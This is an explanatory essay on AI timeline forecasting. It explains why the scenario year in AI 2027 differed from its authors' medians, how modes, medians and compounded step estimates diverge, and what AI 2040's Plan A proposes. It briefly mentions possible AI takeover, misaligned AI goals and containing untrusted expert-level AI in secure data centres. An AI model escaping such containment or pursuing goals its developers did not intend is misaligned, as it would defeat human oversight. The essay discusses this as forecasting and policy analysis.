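# Fully Automated AI Research by a Given Year: One Scenario Within a Range of Timelines

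## What do a scenario and a forecast each claim about the year?

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research, to write code and run the experiments that lead to the next system. AI research is fully automated once AI systems can do all of this work without human researchers. Nobody knows when, or whether, this will happen. Forecasters express their uncertainty as probabilities spread over many years. Some of them have also written scenarios, which are detailed stories of one way events could go, and in which full automation has to happen in a particular year.

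*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best known of these stories, describes a fictional company whose AI systems take over its coding early in 2027 and then its research. By December they far outstrip humans at every mental task. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the page, explaining that they did not know when such AI would arrive. At publication, 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year", and their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened, so at publication they should have bet against arrival by the end of 2027 if offered even money.

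There is no contradiction in that, because the dates can refer to different events, and a date means something different in a scenario than in a forecast.

### What full automation would change

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, splits AI research into two kinds of work. Coding turns an idea for an experiment into something that runs. "Research taste" is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI systems do both as well as people, people no longer limit the pace of progress, and a feedback loop becomes possible in which better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones.

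Forecasters disagree about how fast AI would improve once it automated its own research. Ideas get harder to find, and even a very clever researcher needs scarce computing power to run experiments. Both could slow progress. In the *AI 2027* scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, gave his own forecast for that stretch in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026. His median was two years, and his 80th percentile was ten or slightly more. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automation might bring the familiar sort of progress, only faster, or might change what kind of thing AI is.

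The date matters because it limits what people can do beforehand. If a government needs twelve months to write and pass a safety rule, and AI progress has doubled in speed, AI will advance in that time by what used to take two years. Progress may already be about that fast. A November 2026 investigation by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, found that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one year, with human researchers still in control (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Full automation could make progress much faster still. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, argued that companies are not on track to align (make pursue the goals they intend) a system that fully automates AI research, and that early arrival therefore leaves too little time.

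### The rungs of the ladder

Many people predict a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do almost everything. Because definitions vary so much, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term and forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones. The rough definitions below follow the group's later wording where it changed, and the more precise tests come from December 2025.

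| Milestone | Rough meaning | Sharper test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, ACs alone match what its human coders would do without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer AI researchers on their own to the world's best human researchers without AI | An AC whose research taste, on 1% of the computing power, equals that of a staff raised to the level of its top researcher |
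| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

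SAR is closest to the ordinary meaning of "full automation of AI research". With an AC, people still decide what to try next, while a TED-AI could also do most other office work.

Two people who name different years may be predicting different levels of automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a date of around 2032 for the automation of nearly all AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for automated coding (AC), which had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A person could expect automated coding in 2028 and the automation of almost all other AI research four years later.

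Other pairs of dates do conflict. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's expectation, from March 2025, that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That is a more demanding milestone than automated coding, yet Anthropic's date for it is earlier than Kokotajlo's date for automated coding, so better definitions will not resolve the conflict. Which of two forecasters is earlier can also depend on the milestone. A forecaster who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected AC sooner than Lifland does and TED-AI later.

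Subtracting one of a forecaster's medians from another can badly overstate how long the forecaster expects the gap between two milestones to last. When Lifland recorded the AXRP interview in early 2026, his medians were about 2032 for AC, 2035 for TED-AI and 2036 for superintelligence. (He has since moved them much closer.) The medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was around 1.25 years. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AC is equally likely to come in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and TED-AI then takes zero, one or seven more years, again with equal odds. The median for AC is 2032 and the median gap is one year, but the median of the nine possible dates for TED-AI is 2035, because the occasional long delay pushes the total later than the typical delay would.

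The definitions of milestones also change. In the group's work of April 2025, a SAR had to match a company's best researchers if they worked thirty times as fast and were thirty times as numerous. By December 2025 it only had to match the best researchers, so SAR dates from before and after the change refer to different levels of capability. The word "timelines" can also refer to other events entirely. In a November 2026 post on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several meanings, including the time until human decisions can no longer change how events play out.

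### Scenario dates and distributions

A *scenario* is a detailed account of one way events could unfold, not necessarily the most likely one. *AI 2027* is a scenario that its authors call "one of many possible futures". Other scenarios come in sets. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. CFG's *The future of AI* also has five, which its authors chose partly for their variety.

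The *scenario date* is the year in which the story places the milestone, such as 2027 in *AI 2027*. The *default path* is what the authors say would happen if governments and companies did not deliberately intervene. In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 on the default path and in 2040 under the plan the authors recommend.

A *distribution* is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to all possible arrival dates, including "much later" and "never". In December 2025 Lifland's distribution for AC put 10% on arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His *median*, the 50% date, was therefore mid-2032. His *80% interval*, the span from the 10% date to the 90% date, ran about 58 years, from mid-2027 to 2085, with a tenth of the probability outside it at each end. The *mode* is the single year with the highest probability, and it can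 be far from the median. *AI 2027* put the mode at 2027 when it was published.

Lifland reached those figures by adjusting a model's output. With his own parameters, the model's median for AC was late 2030. He added more than a year, chiefly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. A forecast adjusted in this way is called an *all-things-considered forecast*.

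A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If the leading companies stop training in the spring of 2027 and no SAR appears, nobody can call that forecast wrong, because its condition was not met. Conditions also make forecasts harder to compare. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", without that condition. His difference from the AI Futures Project may come partly from the chance he gives to a slowdown. It may also come from disagreement about the technology, and the two estimates alone are not enough to tell.

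### Four ways to be wrong about a year

A scenario date, a forecast's median, a company's target and a policy deadline can all be the same year, but they go wrong in different ways.

If human researchers are still doing essential work at every AI company when 2027 ends, the scenario in *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the date. That would count much less against the authors' forecast, because they had put more than half of their probability on later years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted people to be able to run this sort of check, and wrote that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". The 2030 date in *AI 2040* is harder to check because it assumes that the US and Chinese governments do not intervene. If they do, nobody will be able to observe whether the date was right.

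A single outcome cannot refute a median. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an August interview in which Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. Arrival in 2027 or 2033 would not prove him wrong. Stronger evidence against a forecaster would be a long run of medians that are consistently too late or consistently too early, or an earlier observation that the forecaster's distribution had made very unlikely. An observation of the second kind came within three months, when METR's findings at Anthropic implied, on the AI Futures Project's reading, that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The team published new forecasts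 five days after the METR report.

A company's target states what it intends to do. OpenAI, for instance, aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Managers can set a target that they privately think they will miss, so we can infer little from the date alone about how likely anyone thinks success is. OpenAI will have missed its target if the system does not exist when April 2028 begins, although outsiders may struggle to tell because the term "AI researcher" is vague. Anthropic's 2025 statement was bolder. It was an expectation about the world, and it will have been wrong if early 2027 passes without anything like the AI it described.

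A policy deadline can be too early or too late, but it can't be true or false. If a law required AI companies to have an emergency shutdown procedure ready by January 2029, critics could say that the milestone came first, or that the companies spent money on a danger that was still decades away. Whoever sets such a deadline should look at the early end of the distribution. On Lifland's December 2025 figures, a rule about automated coders that took effect at his median date would have a 50% chance of coming too late. *AI 2040* calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", so its 2040 date is much like a deadline.

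### Why put a date in a story at all?

The AI Futures Project published a distribution, along with pages of supporting estimates. It also wrote a story because, as it put it in 2025, very few people had "even attempted to articulate any plausible path" through the development of superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that people would say an AI takeover could happen but not work out what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics a specific step to object to and helps those who agree with it decide what to work on. He also thought that more people would read a story, and that the subject "feels more pressing or real" to them that way than in an abstract argument.

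One good example supports the claim that writing a scenario exposes gaps. The authors tried for some time to write an ending in which the world slows AI down for long enough to solve alignment properly, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. In the hopeful ending they did publish, the company has only a few months' lead and gets somewhat lucky. A probability table would not have revealed that problem. The evidence that scenarios invite disagreement is more mixed. Some readers sent in alternative scenarios, but Lifland found them less exciting than he had hoped, and the criticisms he credits with exposing real errors were aimed at the numerical forecasts. He put the attention the scenario got at roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

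A scenario is true as a whole only if every part of it is true, so each added detail can only lower the odds of the whole. If five independent details each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific account in *AI 2027* of what goals the AIs would end up with. He said vague statements "are more likely to be true", but he thought precise ones were worth having even when each was unlikely.

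The authors should not necessarily have picked the most likely event at every step, because a story built that way can be strangely calm, and therefore unlikely. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the more likely option will leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is about 52%. According to Lifland, the authors chose the most likely answers to the big questions (the timing, whether the AIs' goals go wrong, how far governments get involved) and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. He thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

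So the year deserves to be taken more seriously than, say, the scenario's account of the AIs' goals, because it was one of the things the authors tried to get right. Lifland conceded, though, that one could argue over whether getting it right meant using the median or the mode.

### An arrival without a day

All of this assumes that the automation of AI research can be dated, but Ball writes that it is unlikely to "happen" in one recognisable event. In an important sense, he writes, it is already happening, almost entirely out of public view. This fits METR's account of Anthropic, in which AI is the main cause of much faster progress but humans are still in charge.

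The philosopher Toby Ord compares a vague threshold to the edge of a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from the valley, but as they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that nobody can name the step at which they entered it. Later, they all agree that they are above it. The word "cloud" is useful when they are planning the route and becomes a poor guide only near the edge. Mowshowitz similarly argues that self-improving AI has no exact start time, but that it still helps to speak of a point at which the process has clearly begun.

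The AI Futures Project's definitions reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. They depend on how a company would choose between its AI systems and its human staff. A company may never face that choice, so an observer has to infer what it would do. The evidence for such inferences is already disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

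A one-year disagreement about when the milestone arrived matters little if the forecast is an interval from 2027 to 2085. It matters much more if the forecast is SAR within 2027, because the disagreement is then as long as the period the forecast covers. Two careful people could agree on every fact about a company in December 2027 and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

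## Why can the most likely year still be an unlikely one?

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI (AI that matches top human experts) peaked in 2028. Yet he gave TED-AI only a 27% chance of arriving by the end of that year, as Toby Ord pointed out. These numbers are consistent because the most likely year only needs a higher probability than any other single year. When a forecaster spreads the probability over decades, even the highest probability for a single year can be small.

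That explains how the winning year can be improbable, but not why it comes so early, well ahead of the median.

### Early dates run out and late ones don't

A milestone that nobody has reached can't arrive before today, but it could arrive in fifty years, or never. If the median is four years away, half of the probability falls within those four years and the rest is spread over all the time after them. The probability is therefore concentrated in the early years and thins out into a long tail. Statisticians call this shape *right-skewed* because the tail is on the right of the graph.

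The lognormal distribution is a standard example. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a wait of more than twice the median is as likely as a wait of less than half the median. Suppose the median is 4 years and the spread, written σ (sigma), is 1. The mode is the median times e^(−σ²), or about 1.5 years. The mean, or average wait, is the median times e^(σ²/2), or about 6.6 years. The 80% interval runs from about 1.1 to 14.4 years, and the chance of arrival by the mode is only 16%.

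We can also divide the future into twelve-month blocks, starting today. The second block is the most likely, with 16% of the probability, followed by the third with 14%. A forecaster who had to bet on one block should therefore choose the second, even though that bet has an 84% chance of losing.

The mean comes last because a small chance of a very long wait raises it while hardly changing the median. If this forecaster moved 2% of the probability to a date 500 years away, the mean would rise by about ten years and the median by about a month. A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean, which is a good reason to report a median instead.

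The gap between the mode and the median depends on how unsure the forecaster is. In this table the median is always 4 years.

| Spread (σ) | Mode | Mean | 80% interval | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 years | 4.5 years | 2.1 to 7.6 years | 31% |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 6.6 years | 1.1 to 14.4 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 years | 12.3 years | 0.6 to 27.3 years | 7% |

A forecaster can become less certain without moving the median and end up with an *earlier* most likely year. Someone who followed only that year would think the forecaster now expected AI sooner. Kokotajlo made roughly this kind of change in December 2025, when he kept his model's median and the AI Futures Project published his forecast with more probability at both ends.

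Forecasts of AI also have a long tail because progress may take longer in later years. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly the further ahead it looks, so any given amount of remaining progress would take longer and the probability would spread over more years. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the group more certain about when automated coding would arrive, it replied that on average it should, but that a year of evidence pointing to later arrival might leave the group less certain.

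The lognormal example shows something similar even without slower growth. Suppose four years pass, the milestone has not arrived, and nobody has learned anything else. The new median is another 3.9 years away, almost as far off as at the start. The 80% interval has widened from about 13 years to about 16.

### The forecast with its peak in 2028

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put at least 10% of the probability before the end of 2027 and 27% before the end of 2028, so 2028, his most likely year, had at most about a 17% chance.

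Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The most likely *year* was in the current term, but the most likely *term* was the next one. The current term had only about three years left, which put it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Unlike the median, the mode depends on the size of the periods into which time is divided.

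Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding was more skewed toward long waits than a lognormal. In a lognormal, the ratio of the median wait to the 10% wait equals the ratio of the 90% wait to the median. In Lifland's forecast, the first ratio was about 4 (6.5 years to 1.5) and the second was about 9 (59 years to 6.5). Part of that difference came from his own judgement, since he moved the model's 90% date from 2062 to 2085.

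### Adding up the likeliest steps

A scenario reaches the milestone through a series of events, and a natural way to date them is to give each step its most likely duration. People who plan a project's tasks this way may arrive at a total of four months while expecting the project to take six, because they know that some task will go wrong but not which one.

Suppose five steps must happen one after another, and the time each takes follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 3 months. The gamma is another right-skewed distribution, and it is convenient here because the sum of independent gamma-distributed times with the same scale also follows a gamma distribution. Each step has a mode of (2 − 1) × 3 = 3 months and a mean of 2 × 3 = 6 months. A writer who uses the most likely time for every step will produce a story that lasts 15 months.

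The total follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and the same scale. Its mode is 27 months and its mean is 30. The 80% interval runs from about 19 to 43 months, and the chance of finishing within 15 months is about 3%.

Each of the five steps in the 15-month scenario looks plausible on its own, with a 26% chance of finishing within its three months. But a step can finish at most three months before its most likely time, while it can run a year past it. Over five steps, the delays will almost certainly exceed the time gained.

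Lifland's monthly surprise is another form of the same problem, because it never happens in a story built from the most likely events. A writer can avoid the error by first working out the distribution of the total time and choosing a date from that. The steps then have to add up to the chosen date, so some of them must go slower than their most likely pace.

When the AI Futures Project called 2027 its modal year, it meant the mode of the total. This arithmetic therefore doesn't count against naming 2027, though it would if the year had been derived from a chain of the most likely steps.

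### When one delay predicts another

The 3% figure assumes that the steps are independent, so that a delay in the first doesn't make a delay in the second any more or less likely. That is hard to believe of AI research, because if experiments need far more computing power than expected, several steps will probably run late.

At the opposite extreme, all five steps always take exactly as long as each other. The mean total is still 30 months, but the mode falls to 15 months, which makes the story's date the most likely one, and the chance of finishing within 15 months rises to 26%. How misleading it is to add up each step's most likely duration therefore depends on how strongly the durations are correlated, and real steps presumably fall between the two extremes.

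The AI Futures Project built some of this dependence into its December 2025 model. Some of the model's settings make automation more powerful both before and after the arrival of a superhuman coder (an older and somewhat stricter version of AC). The group also assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding tend to improve quickly at research taste. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had later progress feeding on itself more strongly than the median settings of the group's earlier model implied, compared with 17% of all simulations.

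Kokotajlo was not sure that the link runs in this direction. If the first milestone comes late, companies will have had more years to build up computing power, so the remaining steps might go extremely fast. In the five-step example, this link between a late start and faster later steps would pull the total times towards the middle and usually make a 15-month finish even less likely than 3%.

Finished steps may also speed up the ones that follow, as happens when AI helps with its own research. Suppose each completed step cuts the time for all later steps by 20%. The mean total drops from 30 months to about 20. But a writer who knows about the speed-up will shorten the likeliest times too, and the story will then last about 10 months, which is still half the mean. Acceleration brings the whole thing forward without removing the bias. (A writer who forgot about the acceleration and stuck with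 15 months would, by luck, be less wrong.)

### One run with every setting at its median

Forecasters who use a computer model face a similar problem. A model of AI progress has many uncertain settings, such as how quickly computing power will grow. The forecaster can set each one to its median and run the model once. Or the forecaster can draw the settings at random thousands of times, run the model on each draw and take the median of the resulting dates. Statisticians call the second method a Monte Carlo simulation.

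When several settings are uncertain, putting each at its median doesn't necessarily give the median date. With only one uncertain setting it does, provided that raising it always moves the date in the same direction. In the original five-step example, the median for one step is about 5 months, so a run with every step at its median takes about 25 months. The median of many random runs is 29 months, because in most of them at least one step goes badly wrong.

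A yes-or-no question can make a bigger difference. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model allowed the length of coding task that AI could handle to grow either at a steady exponential rate or at an accelerating one. With the other settings at their medians, the model's date for a superhuman coder was September 2028 in the first case and January 2027 in the second. A single run has to use one case, whereas a set of random runs can include both in proportion to their odds.

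The model that replaced it also had two possible paths after full automation. In its median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before, if better research taste is the only thing driving it. But in 38% of the random runs, the doublings get shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each one takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take about 13 years. If each takes 30% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 19 months. Anyone who looked only at the median run would see no runaway improvement and would miss the 38% of runs in which the doublings get shorter.

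The date from a single run of a model with median settings can help trace how the model works, but quoting it as the model's forecast is risky. In January 2026, after newspapers had compared different kinds of dates with each other, the AI Futures Project published a table that listed the modal year, the median and the date with median settings separately.

### Picking one year

Even a correctly labelled median leaves out most of the forecast. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean between three and five years. In the lognormal example, where the median is exactly 4 years, the chance of arrival in that range is 20%.

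Giving probabilities for two dates is much more informative than naming the most likely year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of automated coding at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. His model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. His estimates show that he expects automated coding fairly soon but leaves a 20% chance that it comes after 2034. That chance would presumably have been higher if he had allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing development.

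The writer of a story has to pick one year, though, and the choice depends on which kind of mistake they most want to avoid. The mode gives the best chance of naming exactly the right year, while the median minimizes the average error. In the lognormal example, a writer who names the second year from now has a 16% chance of being exactly right. One who names the fifth year, which begins at the median, has a 9% chance but will usually miss by less.

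The mode is also practical for a group of writers, because people whose medians differ by years can have nearly the same mode. Lifland told AXRP that this was roughly true of the *AI 2027* team.

A story set at the mode will probably turn out to be too early, and its readers need to know that in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. Another of Kokotajlo's co-authors has since offered a rule of thumb that using the mode is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about what they did. The mode of 1.5 years in the lognormal example is just inside that range, at the 16th percentile, and Kokotajlo's 2028 is well inside it. The mode in the last row of the table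 is outside the range, at the 7th percentile, and so is the 15-month story, at the 3rd.

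## How did AI 2027 and AI 2040 get their years?

Both years seem to have started as one person's median. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027*, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. His median had moved by the time it came out, but the story still used 2027, so *AI 2027* described that as its authors' most likely year instead. The 2030 date in *AI 2040* apparently came in much the same way from Thomas Larsen, who led that project.

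### A median that moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts had been getting earlier for years. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which AI Futures Project treats as a median of about 2070. His median was 2029 by August 2021 and 2027 in December 2022, and it stayed at 2027 for about two years.

He later gave two reasons for using 2027 in the story. One was a set of arguments about how much AI would gain from more training as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The other was a crude version of a method that the team later published as "benchmarks and gaps". It involves estimating when AI will reach the top score on a test of research tasks, then adding time for the parts of a real research job that the test leaves out.

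The AI Futures Project has since published both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI over the period in which the team wrote the story.

| Date | Stage | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Drafting | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | Drafting | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | Publication | 2028 | 2031 |

Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, about two months before publication. He said the main reason was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had by then worked out more carefully. He added that he probably found it convincing because of events like the slowdown in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text).

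Lifland's median moved much further, and in the opposite direction. The story's year was eleven years before his median when drafting began and four years before it by publication. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to the year the whole team thought most likely, but it is less clear that he already thought so in January 2024.

The two versions of the model that Lifland's team published with the story gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was later, at 2030, because he thought the model might be a poor framework or might leave something out. He then added a year to get from the coder to AGI.

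Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the other team members, including himself, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. So when the team published the story, none of them still had a median as early as its date.

### Why the team kept 2027

The team considered setting the whole story a year later. Kokotajlo has said that they decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of extra time and would not really have changed the implications. At the launch, Alexander wrote that they kept 2027 because "it's still [Kokotajlo's] modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)".

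Moving AI 2027's story by a year would have been annoying, because its figures are tied to particular dates and many would have needed redoing. For example, the world's AI uses 38 gigawatts of power at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues first estimated future computing power in early 2024 and put those estimates directly into the text. They wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

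Moving everything a year later would also have changed some of the politics. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, during the US presidential primaries. The Vice President is trailing badly until a treaty with China helps him win in November. With a one-year delay, superintelligence would arrive after the election, under whoever had won it. AI 2027 would have needed a different plot, though Kokotajlo may well be right that the lessons about AI would have been the same.

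The year in AI 2027 came before the forecasting model, although many readers assumed that the team had built the model first and then written a story around its output. Kokotajlo has said that the timelines model was mostly a sanity check, though he rejects the suggestion that the team's research had no meaningful influence on the story. If the team had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible, they would have rewritten the story.

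The team chose to use Kokotajlo's year for AI 2027 rather than an average of everyone's. Lifland said the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He also said that the team had few strong disagreements, and that the others found 2027 plausible enough to be happy to help.

AI 2027 sets the pace of events within 2027 on a different basis. Over that year, the story's AI systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this pace roughly their median guess, but thought that events could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster. The same progress could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Even a reader certain of where AI would stand in January 2027 would have had to allow for the process ending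 anytime from March 2027 to the end of 2031.

AI 2027 also warns that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are much better grounded than the later ones. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those from 2027 onward rely on a guess about how much AI would speed up its own development, and the story's date depends heavily on that guess.

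### What the authors disclosed, and where

AI 2027 called its scenario "our best guess" in the website's foreword. It disclosed in the first footnote, attached to that sentence, that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. He also posted about the change on social media and explained the difference between a median and a mode to the journalist Kevin Roose. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

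Readers could therefore have learned on the first day that 2027 was not the median, but the correction was in a footnote, where it was easier to miss than the year in the title. The introduction to the PDF edition did not include the correction. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote there only that it was "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

Alexander suggested that people read the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario." This was probably the most useful of the early disclosures because it included a rough probability, but it described the team as a whole. The story's timeline was only a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median, so it can't have been nearly as extreme for him as it was for Lifland.

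The foreword's note about modes and medians came more than seven months after publication. In January 2026 the team conceded it had not reported its old medians "very prominently". Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference between modes and medians.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast that held up well but that he published unfinished. He liked the idea of calling the sequel, which became AI 2027, "What 2027 Looks Like". The team also considered "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but the web address they had in mind still included 2027, so the year would have been one of the first things people saw under either title.

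### Which percentile should a story dramatise?

One reader later asked why, given medians of 2028 and 2031, the team hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030. The reader thought choosing the most likely year was slightly disingenuous and also bad tactics. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will conclude that the forecasters are always wrong and ignore whatever else they say. A later date would have kept the story relevant for longer.

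It was Lifland who replied with the rule of thumb about the 15th and 85th percentiles. He also explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started. The reader thought that it had already been 2028 by then, but the published record supports Lifland. (Alexander dates the start of the project to the summer of 2024, not January, but Kokotajlo's median was 2027 on both dates.)

Another participant in the discussion gave a different defense of the year. They said 2027 is when AI arrives if things go roughly as expected, while 2028 and 2031 include an allowance for delays that nobody can predict individually. A story leaves out that allowance, they argued, because it has to be specific. The critic replied that "as expected" should mean somewhere between 2028 and 2031, and that 2027 is the case where everything goes smoothly.

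The critic has the stronger argument. The defence might justify a different story set earlier than its authors' medians, but it doesn't fit how this one got its date. 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, so it already included the delays he expected, and he later changed his mind.

A better argument for an early date is that a warning can be worth giving even when the danger will probably come later. If superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of arriving within three years, and governments would be badly unprepared for it, they may need to think about those three years more urgently than about the following ten. Lifland gave this argument some weight at the time, though he isn't sure whether it affected his decision. He said the story's ability to spread was not an explicit consideration.

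This argument works best when the authors present the story as a warning. It is harder to combine with the foreword's phrases "our best guess" and "our goal is predictive accuracy". A reader who sees those phrases and then a story set in 2027 will naturally assume that the authors expect the events in 2027.

Lifland's rule requires a reasonable percentile and openness. *AI 2027* meets the percentile requirement for Kokotajlo and, by Alexander's description, for the team, although any rule stated in percentiles raises the question of whose to use. It only partly meets the openness requirement. Nothing was hidden, but readers had to find for themselves a fact that changes what the title means.

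Lifland has since said that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's. He hadn't really considered it, because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project. A compromise would have set the story in about 2029 or 2030, as the critic wanted, and close to the date of the team's next story.

### From 2027 to 2030

*AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026. On its default path, companies fully automate AI research in 2030, the same year superintelligence arrives. On the site's front page, AI Futures Project gave a much wider forecast, that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans "within the next 1 to 10 years". It explained that it needed a concrete timeline to write a concrete scenario.

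*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business executives, gives a second-hand account of how the AI 2040 team chose 2030. When work on the project began, Larsen gave roughly even odds that things would go at least as fast as a 2030 date implies, so 2030 had the same role for him as 2027 had for Kokotajlo. The team also wanted its scenarios to cover different years within its range of uncertainty.

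According to Hamamoto, the authors also said that Kokotajlo expected events to move somewhat faster than in the new story. This is consistent with *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which gives his median for full automation as the end of 2028.

The date in AI 2027 came from Kokotajlo and the date in AI 2040 came from Larsen. The difference between them mixes a change over time with a disagreement between two people, so it doesn't show that the team pushed its forecast back by three years. Measuring how a forecast has changed requires comparing dates from the same forecaster.

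The two dates are also close together. Hamamoto reports that when the team finished *AI 2027*, the medians of Kokotajlo's co-authors ranged from 2031 to 2035. In both stories, AI research is automated before 2031. Both therefore depict a fairly early arrival, and neither shows what the 2030s would be like if AI research still needed people.

### What Plan A proposes

Plan A is a recommendation, but it also predicts what would happen if it were adopted. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors gave Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely course, at 25% to 50%. The 2030 date applies to that race, which Plan A is an attempt to avoid.

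In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election. In 2029 the US proposes a deal to China, which accepts. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All training of new models stops, but companies can keep running the models they already have. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

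Research starts again in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident about safety. Companies make almost all their AI research public, so that rivals and outside auditors can check how they train each model, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. Progress comes more from added computing power than from new algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.

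Each side builds its new data centres in a country where the other could destroy them, to deter both from leaving the deal. China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia.

In AI 2040, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and the countries pause there. Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* that they pause because people might be able to contain systems at that level in secure data centres even without fully trusting them, which would not work with a superintelligence. The contained systems spend the following years on alignment research, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

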